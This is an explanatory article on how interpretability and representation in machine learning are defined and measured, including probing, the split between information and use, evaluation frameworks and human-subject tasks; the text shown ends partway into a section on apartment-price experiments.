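# Defining Interpretation and Representation Quantitatively in Machine Learning

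## The two words and what it means to measure them

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand a model or its outputs. A representation is a state inside a model that stands for something, as a dot on a map stands for a town. Neither has an agreed unit or test, although research papers use both words as though everyone agreed on them. In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and called for a rigorous science of it. Researchers have since proposed many ways to measure interpretability and representation, and the proposals often disagree. Some of the disagreement is about method, but a good deal of it arises because people use the same word to mean different things.

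### Two ordinary claims

Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns "approve" or "reject", and an employee calls the model "interpretable". She may mean that it is short enough to read in full, like a list of ten rules. She may mean that a loan officer who has worked with it for a while can predict its decision on the next application. Or she may be thinking of the applicant. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations of AI systems come about, starts with someone whom a credit-scoring system has just rejected and who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what would have to change for a different result.

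A model can easily be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. A ten-rule model can be full of terms the applicant doesn't understand, such as "revolving utilisation". A model with millions of parameters, too many for anyone to read, might still come with a letter that correctly tells the applicant that another £200 of monthly income would have changed the decision. Each sense also needs a different test. Anyone can count a model's rules. To learn whether loan officers can predict the model, the bank has to give them new applications and compare their answers with the model's. To test the letter, the bank has to run a trial with applicants and rerun the model with the extra £200 to check that the letter was true.

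The other claim is "this layer represents grammatical number", where number is the difference between singular and plural. A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer arithmetically combines a list of incoming numbers with stored numbers, called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for such a list, which may or may not be a representation. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies BERT, a language model from Google, in a version with twelve layers that each produce 768 numbers for every word of a sentence.

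The weights start as random values. Training adjusts them in many small steps to improve the network's output on examples; BERT, for instance, was trained to fill in hidden words. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the internal states change with every sentence. An untrained network's internal states also vary with the input, so a pattern in a layer does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

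In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", an example from Lasri and colleagues, a model has to match the verb to "boy" rather than the nearer noun "keys" to produce "goes" instead of "go". The claim that a layer represents grammatical number might mean only that its activations for "boy" differ in some regular way from its activations for "boys". A researcher can check that with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell singular from plural from the activations alone. The claim might instead mean that the network relies on this difference when it produces the verb. A researcher can test that with an intervention that erases the difference, to see whether the model then gets the verb wrong. Neither test settles whether the layer represents number in a still stronger sense, in which a state stands for plurality and can be in error, so that a plural state at "boy" would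 misrepresent the sentence.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four questions about a state in a system: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it. If carrying information is enough for representation, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but in a format that needs much further processing. Baker and colleagues treat the different concepts as suited to different research, rather than treating the stricter ones as more correct.

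Whether the criterion for representation is information or use affects what counts as a representation, at least for grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on number information that a simple probe can locate. But in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found marks on plural nouns in Pythia-70m, a small language model, and only some of these marks affected the verb when altered. The other marks therefore represent number if the criterion is information, but not if it is use.

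"Use" also needs a definition, because a state can evidently take part in a computation without being necessary for it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny networks to close nested brackets. In harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate the depth of nesting from the internal states (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67), but removing the part of the state that the probe had found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Other interventions in the same study suggest that this part of the state still helps to determine which earlier bracket supplies information to the current one.

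### Interpretation, interpretability and explanation

"Interpretation" means both an activity and its result. A researcher is interpreting when she looks through the sentences on which one unit in a layer has a high value and decides that the unit marks plurals. Her interpretation is the claim "this unit marks plurals", which other people can check and which may be false. Interpretability is a property of a model that comes in degrees and depends on who is interpreting it. In an explanation, the researcher tells someone else what she found.

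Zhong describes this with two terms from knowledge management, "sense-reading" and "sense-giving". An analyst makes sense of the evidence and gives an account of it to a recipient, who must then make sense of the account and may understand it differently than the analyst intended. Zhong also distinguishes a person's interpreting from running software that extracts evidence from a model. The software can finish running without anyone understanding anything, so whether someone has understood must be observed separately.

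An "interpretability score" can measure different things, so readers need to know which one it measures. The time analysts took, or how often two of them agreed, measures the activity of interpreting. Testing whether "this unit marks plurals" predicts the unit's behaviour on new sentences measures the resulting interpretation. Neither measures how much a rejected applicant understood, because whether an explanation is clear is a separate question from whether it is accurate.

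Two definitions from 2026 show how differently authors can distinguish interpretability from explainability. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability structurally, as whether one can understand or approximate a model's inner workings. They liken it to the length of the shortest description of the model, and note that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant. They define explainability as the ability to connect one's understanding of the model with existing knowledge of the field, so it generally requires some interpretability. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, an event or an account, and explainability as the capacity to construct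 and communicate an account meant to make something understandable.

The two definitions give different results for the ten-rule loan model when the applicant has never heard of revolving utilisation. Gambhir and colleagues would have to call the model highly interpretable because its structure is very simple, but on Zhong's definition it is hardly interpretable for this applicant. The two also differ on "explainable". A banker who can relate the rules to what is known about why people default has met the physicists' condition without speaking to any applicant.

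Other papers use "interpretability" differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, as stated in a footnote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines interpretability as an effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. On this definition, interpretability is a research field, not something a model can have more or less of.

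The most important choice for measurement is probably whether the definition refers to a person. If it does, one model can have a different score for each kind of person, and its developer cannot report a single score. Leaving people out of the definition makes the score easier to obtain and compare, but researchers still have to show whether it has anything to do with human understanding.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

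Philosophers of mind split a representation into a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what that state stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In the claim about grammatical number, the content is "plural" or "singular", and the vehicle is some pattern among the 768 numbers, though the phrase "this layer" doesn't specify which pattern.

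Vehicles and contents need not match one to one. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate patterns for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs, so the same content can have different vehicles. One vehicle can also have several contents. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a single unit in an image classifier, reported in earlier work by other researchers, that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Williams and colleagues argue that distinguishing vehicle from content lets researchers ask separately what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the other.

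Much current research uses the word "feature" for both a representation's content and its vehicle. In older machine learning, a feature is an attribute of the input data, such as the income column in the bank's table. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts that usage with the newer one, in which features are abstractions that capture something internal to the model. Definitions within the newer usage differ. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats features as contents, defining a feature as a property of the input that humans can interpret and that the model's activations encode. Given the word "dog", the features might be "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) follows the same usage. Barez and colleagues treat features as vehicles, defining a feature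 as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. Their definition therefore requires that the model use the structure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, drop that condition. They define a feature as any subspace of a model's internal states and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything.

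Authors also switch between senses of "feature" within a single paper. Iwan Williams's essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two of the best-known papers in the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the dog. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the colour red as an example of a feature and elsewhere called features directions in activation space.

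This can especially mislead readers about quantities. A common tool in this research is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a short list of active units from a very large set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" for these units and the directions that belong to them. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a team at the AI company Anthropic that trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units on the internal states of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found one unit that was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. "The model has 34 million features" is roughly true of vehicles, but only because the team chose an autoencoder of that size. Applied to contents, it would mean that the model distinguishes 34 million properties of text, which nobody has shown.

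One reader who replied to Williams's essay thought that confusing vehicle with content was fairly harmless. The reader worried more about confusing features that researchers find by their statistical patterns with features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. This second mistake confuses carrying information with being used, and researchers can still make it when they carefully distinguish vehicle from content.

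"Representation" is also used loosely in machine learning. It often means any internal state, as Williams and colleagues note, so a paper may compare "the representations in layer 5" without claiming that they stand for anything.

### From a word to a number

Psychologists have dealt with this kind of problem for more than a century in measuring intelligence. Intelligence is a construct, a concept that cannot be observed directly and can be measured only through indicators, such as answers to test items. Psychologists start with the loose everyday idea that some people are better than others at working things out. They then choose an explicit definition, such as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, which already rules out a vocabulary test. Next, they set a procedure, such as completing a fixed number of patterns with a missing piece, within a time limit and without help.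 Finally, they choose a rule for turning the answers into a score, usually by comparing each person with others of the same age on a scale where the average is 100.

An operational definition of a concept names the procedure for measuring it. A proxy is a quantity used in place of the concept because it is easier to obtain, as when a researcher studying intelligence has no test results and uses years of schooling because those records are available. Construct validity concerns whether a test score captures what the word "intelligence" means, which someone may doubt even if they accept every step of the measurement procedure.

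Many definitions of interpretability don't include a way to score it. Zhong calls the definitions in *GFGE* conceptual working definitions, not measurement scales, because what counts as "meaningful" depends on a person's task and background. To score the loan model, the bank might define interpretability as "a loan officer can predict the model's decisions", let thirty officers study the model for an hour, and have each of them predict its decisions on fifty new applications. This test is a forward simulation, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The number of rules in the model would be a proxy for that score. If the model approves 80 per cent of all applications, a score of 85 per cent is only slightly better than the 80 per cent or so that would be expected from an officer who wrote "approve" every time.

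For the layer, the corresponding figure might be a probe's accuracy at telling singular from plural in new sentences. The random baseline comes from the same probe on a network with random weights, which corresponds to the officer who always writes "approve". Without this baseline, a high score can be misleading. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that one popular kind of score, for automatically written descriptions of what a unit responds to, can be high even on random structure.

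Joshi and colleagues also borrow two terms from statistics. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. A probe's estimand is how well a property can be read from a model's internal states. How much the output would change if someone altered those states is a different estimand, and a better probe would still not measure it. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often measure the first and write as if they had measured the second. If a probe can tell from some layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they accept the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Under the loosest concept of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, however, anything decodable is represented, so the second conclusion holds too. Whether the probe's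 accuracy supports that conclusion therefore depends on the definition of representation, which researchers need to state beforehand.

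## The 2017 call for a rigorous science, and choosing what to measure

Before 2017, researchers usually gave one of two arguments that a model was interpretable. Some built a system for a practical task and reasoned that if people found it useful, it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as lists of rules or linear models with few inputs, to be interpretable and then searched that class for the most accurate model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) objected that both practices largely rely on the standard "you'll know it when you see it".

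They saw some value in this standard. People are the right judges of what people can understand, so if a rule list looks understandable to them, that is some evidence that it is. Psychologists call this face validity. But the standard doesn't help much with comparisons. Everyone may agree that rule lists are interpretable without knowing whether a list of forty rules is as interpretable as a list of five, or how to compare a linear model that uses six inputs with a model that compares each new case to six typical past cases. A doctor may also need something different from a model than a loan applicant does.

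Doshi-Velez and Kim's own definition is loose. They took a dictionary meaning of "interpret" and added "to a human". They admitted that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and planned to get operational definitions from data by finding out which explanations help which people with which tasks.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems don't need to be interpretable, such as software that sorts letters by postcode and aircraft collision avoidance systems. They consider explanations unnecessary when mistakes do little harm, or when engineers have studied the problem and tested the system well enough to trust it.

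The need arises when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that people care about something they haven't managed to write into the model's objective or its tests. A bank may want its model to be fair, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and the data may contain biases nobody has thought of. A clinical system may choose the drug that best controls cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking it. Developers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a scientist can't say in advance what she hopes to learn. In such cases an explanation lets people compare the model's reasoning with what they care about but couldn't formalise.

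Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and plan for it. If a model has the wrong objective, its error bars don't include that mistake, and more data will only make it better at optimizing that objective.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the objectives developers train models on and what matters when people use them. One of his examples comes from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would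 have lost the treatment that had improved their survival. Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal this problem, but a doctor who saw that the model lowered the risk for asthma might well object.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use a system do their real task with it. If the system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients and the researcher counts the correct diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person provides the explanations. These experiments take a lot of experts' time and need careful design, but they require the fewest assumptions because they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose. Still, a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

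A human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). Researchers can recruit more people for less money and can isolate one factor, such as time pressure, but they have to assume that the simpler task keeps what matters about the real one. That assumption can fail. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found forward simulation to be a weak predictor of success in real tasks.

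A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, so it doesn't need an ethics board's approval. The researcher instead computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses. If a new algorithm finds models with fewer inputs, this is evidence about interpretability only if someone has already shown that people understand such models better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow this kind of evaluation when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical, though in those cases there may be no evidence that the proxy tracks interpretability.

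Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly recommend that researchers match the evaluation to the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors needs an experiment with doctors, or at least a human experiment on a closely related task. If a paper claims only to find better models within a class that others have already validated, a functionally grounded evaluation is enough.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

To connect the three kinds of evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well the method worked for that task. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under the age of 30 in the United States. (A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about a case, and its depth is the largest number of questions it can ask about one case.)

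With enough cells filled in, a researcher could factorise the table, in the same way that a streaming service analyses its viewers' ratings of films. The calculation gives each task $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each method $j$ a list $v_j$ of the same length, and chooses these numbers so that

$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_k u_{ik} v_{jk}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the performance in the cell. Suppose there are two factors, which turn out to mean "quick to read" and "shows the overall pattern". A bedside decision might get the numbers (0.9, 0.1), a study of a large genetic data set (0.1, 0.9), and a shallow tree (0.8, 0.3). The predicted performance of the tree is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 at the bedside, but only 0.35 for the genetic study. For a new task, a few measured cells would be enough to estimate the task's numbers and predict which of the other methods are worth trying.

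The calculation wouldn't name the factors, so researchers would have to guess what each one means and test the guess, which they could do with cheaper human-grounded experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered some initial guesses. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or a general pattern, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media may need similar explanations, since both involve a quick decision about a single case. Methods might differ in the units that make up their explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A chunk could be a raw input, a concept such as "neurological disorder", or a typical past case. Methods might also differ in how many chunks they use, whether the chunks build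 on one another, how they combine, and whether the explanation involves uncertainty.

Nobody seems to have built the matrix. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected it to be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application. The cells would also need a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to measure correct diagnoses and discoveries in genetics on the same one. In 2020, *Explanation from Specification* still described the matrix as a proposed project. Its own approach is to skip the factorisation and find out directly what each task requires before designing an algorithm.

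Doshi-Velez has since worked on two smaller grids. In the one by Liao and colleagues, the rows are uses of explanations and the columns are criteria such as faithfulness (whether the explanation accurately reflects the model) and compactness. They filled it in by surveying experts and crowd workers about what matters, and did not measure anyone's performance.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) probably came closest to filling in part of the matrix, in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They call testing every combination of explanation and task "impractical". They also changed the columns from methods to properties of explanations, because knowing that one method beat another in an experiment doesn't tell you why, and the result may differ in another experiment. But a survey they cite found more than 100 mathematical formulas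 for these properties, so with ten tasks the matrix would have over a thousand cells.

To reduce the amount of testing on people, Nofshin and colleagues ran the experiments on simulated users first. Each simulated user was a small decision tree, trained on the information a person would see. It had to predict a model's output, predict how the output would change if one input changed, and tell whether the model had used a forbidden input such as gender. The explanations were lists of weights showing how much each input mattered. All were as faithful as possible, and some also had to be sparse (few non-zero weights), robust (similar for similar inputs) or both. The researchers then tested the most promising combinations on real people, who did best with the properties that the simulation had predicted. This suggests that simulation can help researchers decide which cells to fill first. But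 the tasks were simplified and the researchers wrote the models' formulas themselves, so none of the cells contains results from experts doing their own jobs.

### Whether there is one thing to define

The matrix would be of little use if "interpretability" covered several unrelated things. Lipton argued in 2016 that it is "not a monolithic concept" and divided what people call interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is about how the model works. Post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a trained model or its decisions, often without showing how the model works.

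Transparency can mean several things. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Lipton calls a model algorithmically transparent if we understand its training procedure, for instance if we can prove that it always arrives at the same solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are arguably more algorithmically transparent than deep neural networks. But nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and if engineers have constructed the inputs with elaborate formulas, the weights have little intuitive meaning. Even with simple inputs, a weight can be misleading. Lipton notes that flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending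 on whether the model also includes old age as an input.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, images that highlight the pixels a decision depended on, and lists of similar past cases. Humans are interpretable only in this sense, since we explain our decisions without knowing how our brains reached them. Lipton points out that such explanations can be plausible but false, as when an admissions office attributes its decisions to applicants' "leadership" but actually discriminates by race.

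Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition covers both groups. They wanted human-grounded tests to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether it is the model itself or a post-hoc account. This makes methods easier to compare, but it hides the fact that a post-hoc account, such as a letter to a rejected applicant, can misdescribe the model, while a complete list of the ten rules the model follows can't. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) therefore score a description both on whether it is simple enough for its user to understand and on how accurately it describes what the system does. A printout of every parameter in a network would get full marks for accuracy and almost none for simplicity. They also warn that people prefer simple descriptions, so a researcher who relies on human ratings alone may end up with explanations that are merely persuasive.

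Maya Krishnan made a more radical objection in a 2019 article, *Against Interpretability*. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she finds the concept unclear and hard to implement. She also observes that people mostly want interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness or privacy, and argues that they should pursue those ends directly, with whatever tools work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes her complaint that the focus on interpretability limits the available solutions by "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances without understanding the model.

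Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept much of this. They note that researchers on fairness and privacy made rapid progress once they had formal criteria, without needing interpretability. The disagreement is about ends that nobody has fully specified. The bank's comparison only finds discrimination against groups that someone thought to compare. In the pneumonia case, the hospital could pursue its end directly by letting the model allocate treatment in a trial and counting deaths. This would probably expose the problem with asthma, but only after it had harmed patients. Reading the model beforehand would be much better, as long as the doctors who read it notice the problem. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Krishnan's argument is a good reason not to assume that they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends comparing interpretability methods with the alternatives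 whenever safety is at stake.

A simpler answer to Lipton's objection, which he more or less gives himself, is that a claim about interpretability has to fix a specific definition. That definition can be relative to a purpose and a user. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) include relevance among their criteria for judging interpretations and stress the role of the human audience. Liao and colleagues similarly argue, from research on human explanation, that an explanation fills a gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for their goal, so its quality depends on both.

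Nofshin and colleagues give an example with a single loan model. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer a short explanation that leaves out minor factors, while an employee checking whether the model used gender needs every factor, however small. The same explanation could be the best available for the applicant and useless for the employee. These judgments conflict only if someone asks which explanation is more interpretable in general. The drawback of judging explanations by purpose is that a score for one purpose can't be compared with a score for another. Researchers should state the purpose before they run the test, because otherwise they can pick whichever purpose makes their method look best.

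### A shallow tree for pneumonia patients

Lipton distinguishes between the size of a model and the work needed to get one prediction from it. For example, a decision tree of depth 3 that estimates the risk of death for patients with pneumonia contains at most seven questions, and each patient needs at most three of them. A tree of depth 10 can contain 1,023 questions, although each patient still needs at most ten. Because trees can grow this large, Lipton denies that decision trees are interpretable by nature.

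The hospital first has to write down its purpose, which is to help doctors decide whom to admit and, in particular, to let them overrule the tree when it is wrong. The user is an emergency doctor who knows a lot of medicine but no machine learning and has perhaps two minutes per patient. The claim is that doctors make better admission decisions when they see the tree's questions and answers for a patient than when they see only the risk estimate. This claim is about a real task, so it calls for an application-grounded evaluation.

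The researchers could give doctors a set of past cases, with two minutes for each, and randomly assign each doctor to see either the estimate alone or the estimate with the questions. Without the group that sees only the estimate, they couldn't tell whether the explanation helped the doctors or just the prediction did. A third group could get a short explanation from an experienced colleague, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest. The cases should include some where the tree is wrong, such as patients with asthma.

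The researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct decision. It would be better to have a panel of specialists judge which patients needed to be in hospital than to score the doctors against who died in the records. The patients with asthma in the records survived because of their treatment, so scoring against deaths would reward doctors who send such patients home, and the test would contain the same mistake as the model.

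Other claims about the same tree need other evaluations:

| Claim | User and time | Evaluation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the questions improves admission decisions | Emergency doctor, two minutes per patient | Doctors decide on past cases with and without the questions | The cases resemble the ones doctors will meet |
| Doctors can predict the tree's output | Emergency doctor, two minutes per patient | Forward simulation | Predicting the tree helps doctors decide whom to admit |
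| Reviewers can find dangerous rules before the hospital uses the tree | Safety committee, several days | Reviewers look for errors that researchers have planted in similar trees | The planted errors resemble real ones |
| A new algorithm finds more accurate trees of depth 3 | None | Accuracy on new records | Earlier experiments have shown that doctors can use trees of this depth |

Forward simulation would be a poor choice for the hospital. A doctor looking at the tree can predict its output by answering three questions, so nearly everyone would score high, including doctors who never noticed anything odd about asthma. The third claim is the one to test against Krishnan's objection. A statistician who never sees the tree could look for the same errors by comparing its estimates across groups of patients. If she finds as many as the committee does, the hospital doesn't need an interpretable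 tree to find them.

### The same request in 2026

In 2026, nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues were still asking for precise definitions in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 11 per cent as formally defining what they were trying to achieve, and 11 per cent as including a user study. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent, which makes the error rate about as large as the two smaller figures. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

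They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Still, about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people who had found them useful may have been more likely to respond.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that research on explanations shouldn't put off definitions the way deep learning put off theory. Deep learning engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why, but anyone could see predictions getting more accurate. Research on explanations has no such clear signal of progress, so they expect that more methods will probably add to the confusion. This seems right for methods meant to help someone do something, which are the main target of their criticism. They exempt research that studies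 the insides of models mainly for scientific understanding.

The definitions they want have to specify what is being explained and to whom, but needn't be purely mathematical. They hold up as an example the counterfactual explanation, which has the precise objective of finding the smallest change to the input that would change the output. The letter telling the loan applicant about the extra £200 is an explanation of this kind. Even this definition needs a purpose, because a letter telling her that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger might be accurate but give her nothing she could act on.

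The paper ends with a checklist of five questions for authors and reviewers:

1. Does the paper define precisely what its explanations should achieve, for a stated use and user?
2. Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
3. Does it test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, in a way that fits the stated objective?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, rather than saying that explanations "help trust"?
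5. Does it test the method with people in the setting where they would use it?

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't expect a single paper to satisfy all five. Where a test with users is impossible, they accept an automated score if someone has validated it as a proxy for how well people do on the specific task. Doshi-Velez and Kim set a similar condition for functionally-grounded evaluation, but they wrote of validating a class of models, which suggests that one validation might serve many purposes. Under the 2026 version, evidence that shorter explanations help emergency doctors wouldn't justify using length as a score for the employee checking a loan model for gender.

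## Measuring interpretability with human subjects

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers who test interpretability on people give them a task and record what they do. The four common tasks require different abilities, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### The four tasks

In a forced choice, a participant sees two explanations of the same decision and has to pick the better one. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers two letters for each of fifty rejected applicants, one with three reasons and one with ten. If the officers pick the shorter letter 35 times, they have chosen it in 70 per cent of the comparisons, against the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. The test is quick, and the researcher doesn't need to know whether either letter is true. But it measures only what people prefer, which may not be what helps them. In *Evaluating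 Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants rated the quality of explanations and also tried to predict a model's behaviour. Their ratings did not seem to predict how much an explanation helped. They gave some of the highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, yet these did not clearly improve their predictions.

In a forward simulation, participants study the model, or explanations of some of its decisions, and then predict its output for new inputs. They need to know to predict the model's output even when they think it is wrong. If the output is a number, such as a price, the researcher records how far off each guess is. A control group should do the same task without explanations, because people can often guess a sensible model's output from common sense. Explanations of the new inputs themselves can also give the answer away. For example, participants who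 read "rejected because of high debts" only have to copy the decision.

Counterfactual simulation avoids this by asking about a case that the explanation doesn't cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for a task in which people say what would have to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants an input, the model's output and an explanation, and asked them to predict the output for a changed version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's version to test explanations from language models. In the bank, an officer might learn that the model rejected someone who earns £1,800 a month, and have to predict its decision at £2,000. This measures whether she understands what the decision depends on, but her score also depends on which changes the researcher picks. If few of them alter the output, a participant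 who always answers "same as before" will score well.

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a large collection of documents. A topic model treats each theme, or topic, as a list of probabilities for words, and each document as a mixture of topics. Nobody tells the program what the topics are, so its topics can't be checked against a list of correct ones. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead tested whether people could see what the words in a topic had in common. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, since a word that was rare everywhere might stand out just for being rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people readily find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and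 "cow". The score is the share of people who find the intruder, which would be about 17 per cent if everyone guessed. One topic from New York Times articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", which was one of the model's words for the topic, not the intruder.

In a second version, participants read the title and first few sentences of a document and saw four topics, each shown as a list of eight words. Three were the topics that the model gave the most weight in that document. The fourth, the intruder, had little weight, and participants had to identify it. The score for each answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's weight to the weight of the topic the participant chose. A correct answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores lower the more weight the chosen topic has. If the intruder has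 a weight of 1 per cent and the participant picks a topic with 20 per cent, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

Chang and colleagues used both versions to compare three kinds of topic model. Researchers had usually compared such models by how well they predicted the words of new documents. The correlated topic model generally did best by that standard, but people had the most trouble spotting intruders in its topics. This may be partly due to the test, because the correlated topic model looks for topics that tend to occur together. The intruder may therefore come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot even when both topics make sense.

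A high score on the intruder test means that people can see a theme in items a model has grouped together, but they may still be unable to predict anything the model does.

### Correcting for easy guesses

In the invented example of a loan model that approves 80 per cent of applications, an officer who predicts 85 per cent of its decisions does little better than one who always answers "approve". One way to correct for this is to subtract the base rate $b$, here 80 per cent, from the officer's accuracy $a$, and divide by the largest improvement anyone could make:

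$$\frac{a-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.85-0.80}{1-0.80} = 0.25$$

The officer has made a quarter of the possible improvement. In a balanced test set, the researcher picks the applications so that the model approves half of them. Always answering "approve" is then right 50 per cent of the time, so an officer with 85 per cent accuracy has made (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70 of the possible improvement.

These two results describe different abilities. Suppose two officers take the first test, with 80 approvals and 20 rejections. One correctly predicts all 80 approvals but only 5 rejections, and the other correctly predicts 68 approvals and 17 rejections. Both get 85 right, so both have a corrected score of 0.25. They then take a balanced test with 40 approvals and 40 rejections, and each recognises both kinds of decision as well as before. The first officer gets 50 of the 80 right, which is again 0.25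 after correction. The second gets 68 right, which is 0.70. She was much better at recognising rejections on both tests, but their scores differed only on the balanced one. A researcher who can't balance the test can at least report the accuracy for approvals and rejections separately.

### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly. An experimenter can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs to a model, and measure what people then do. They ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

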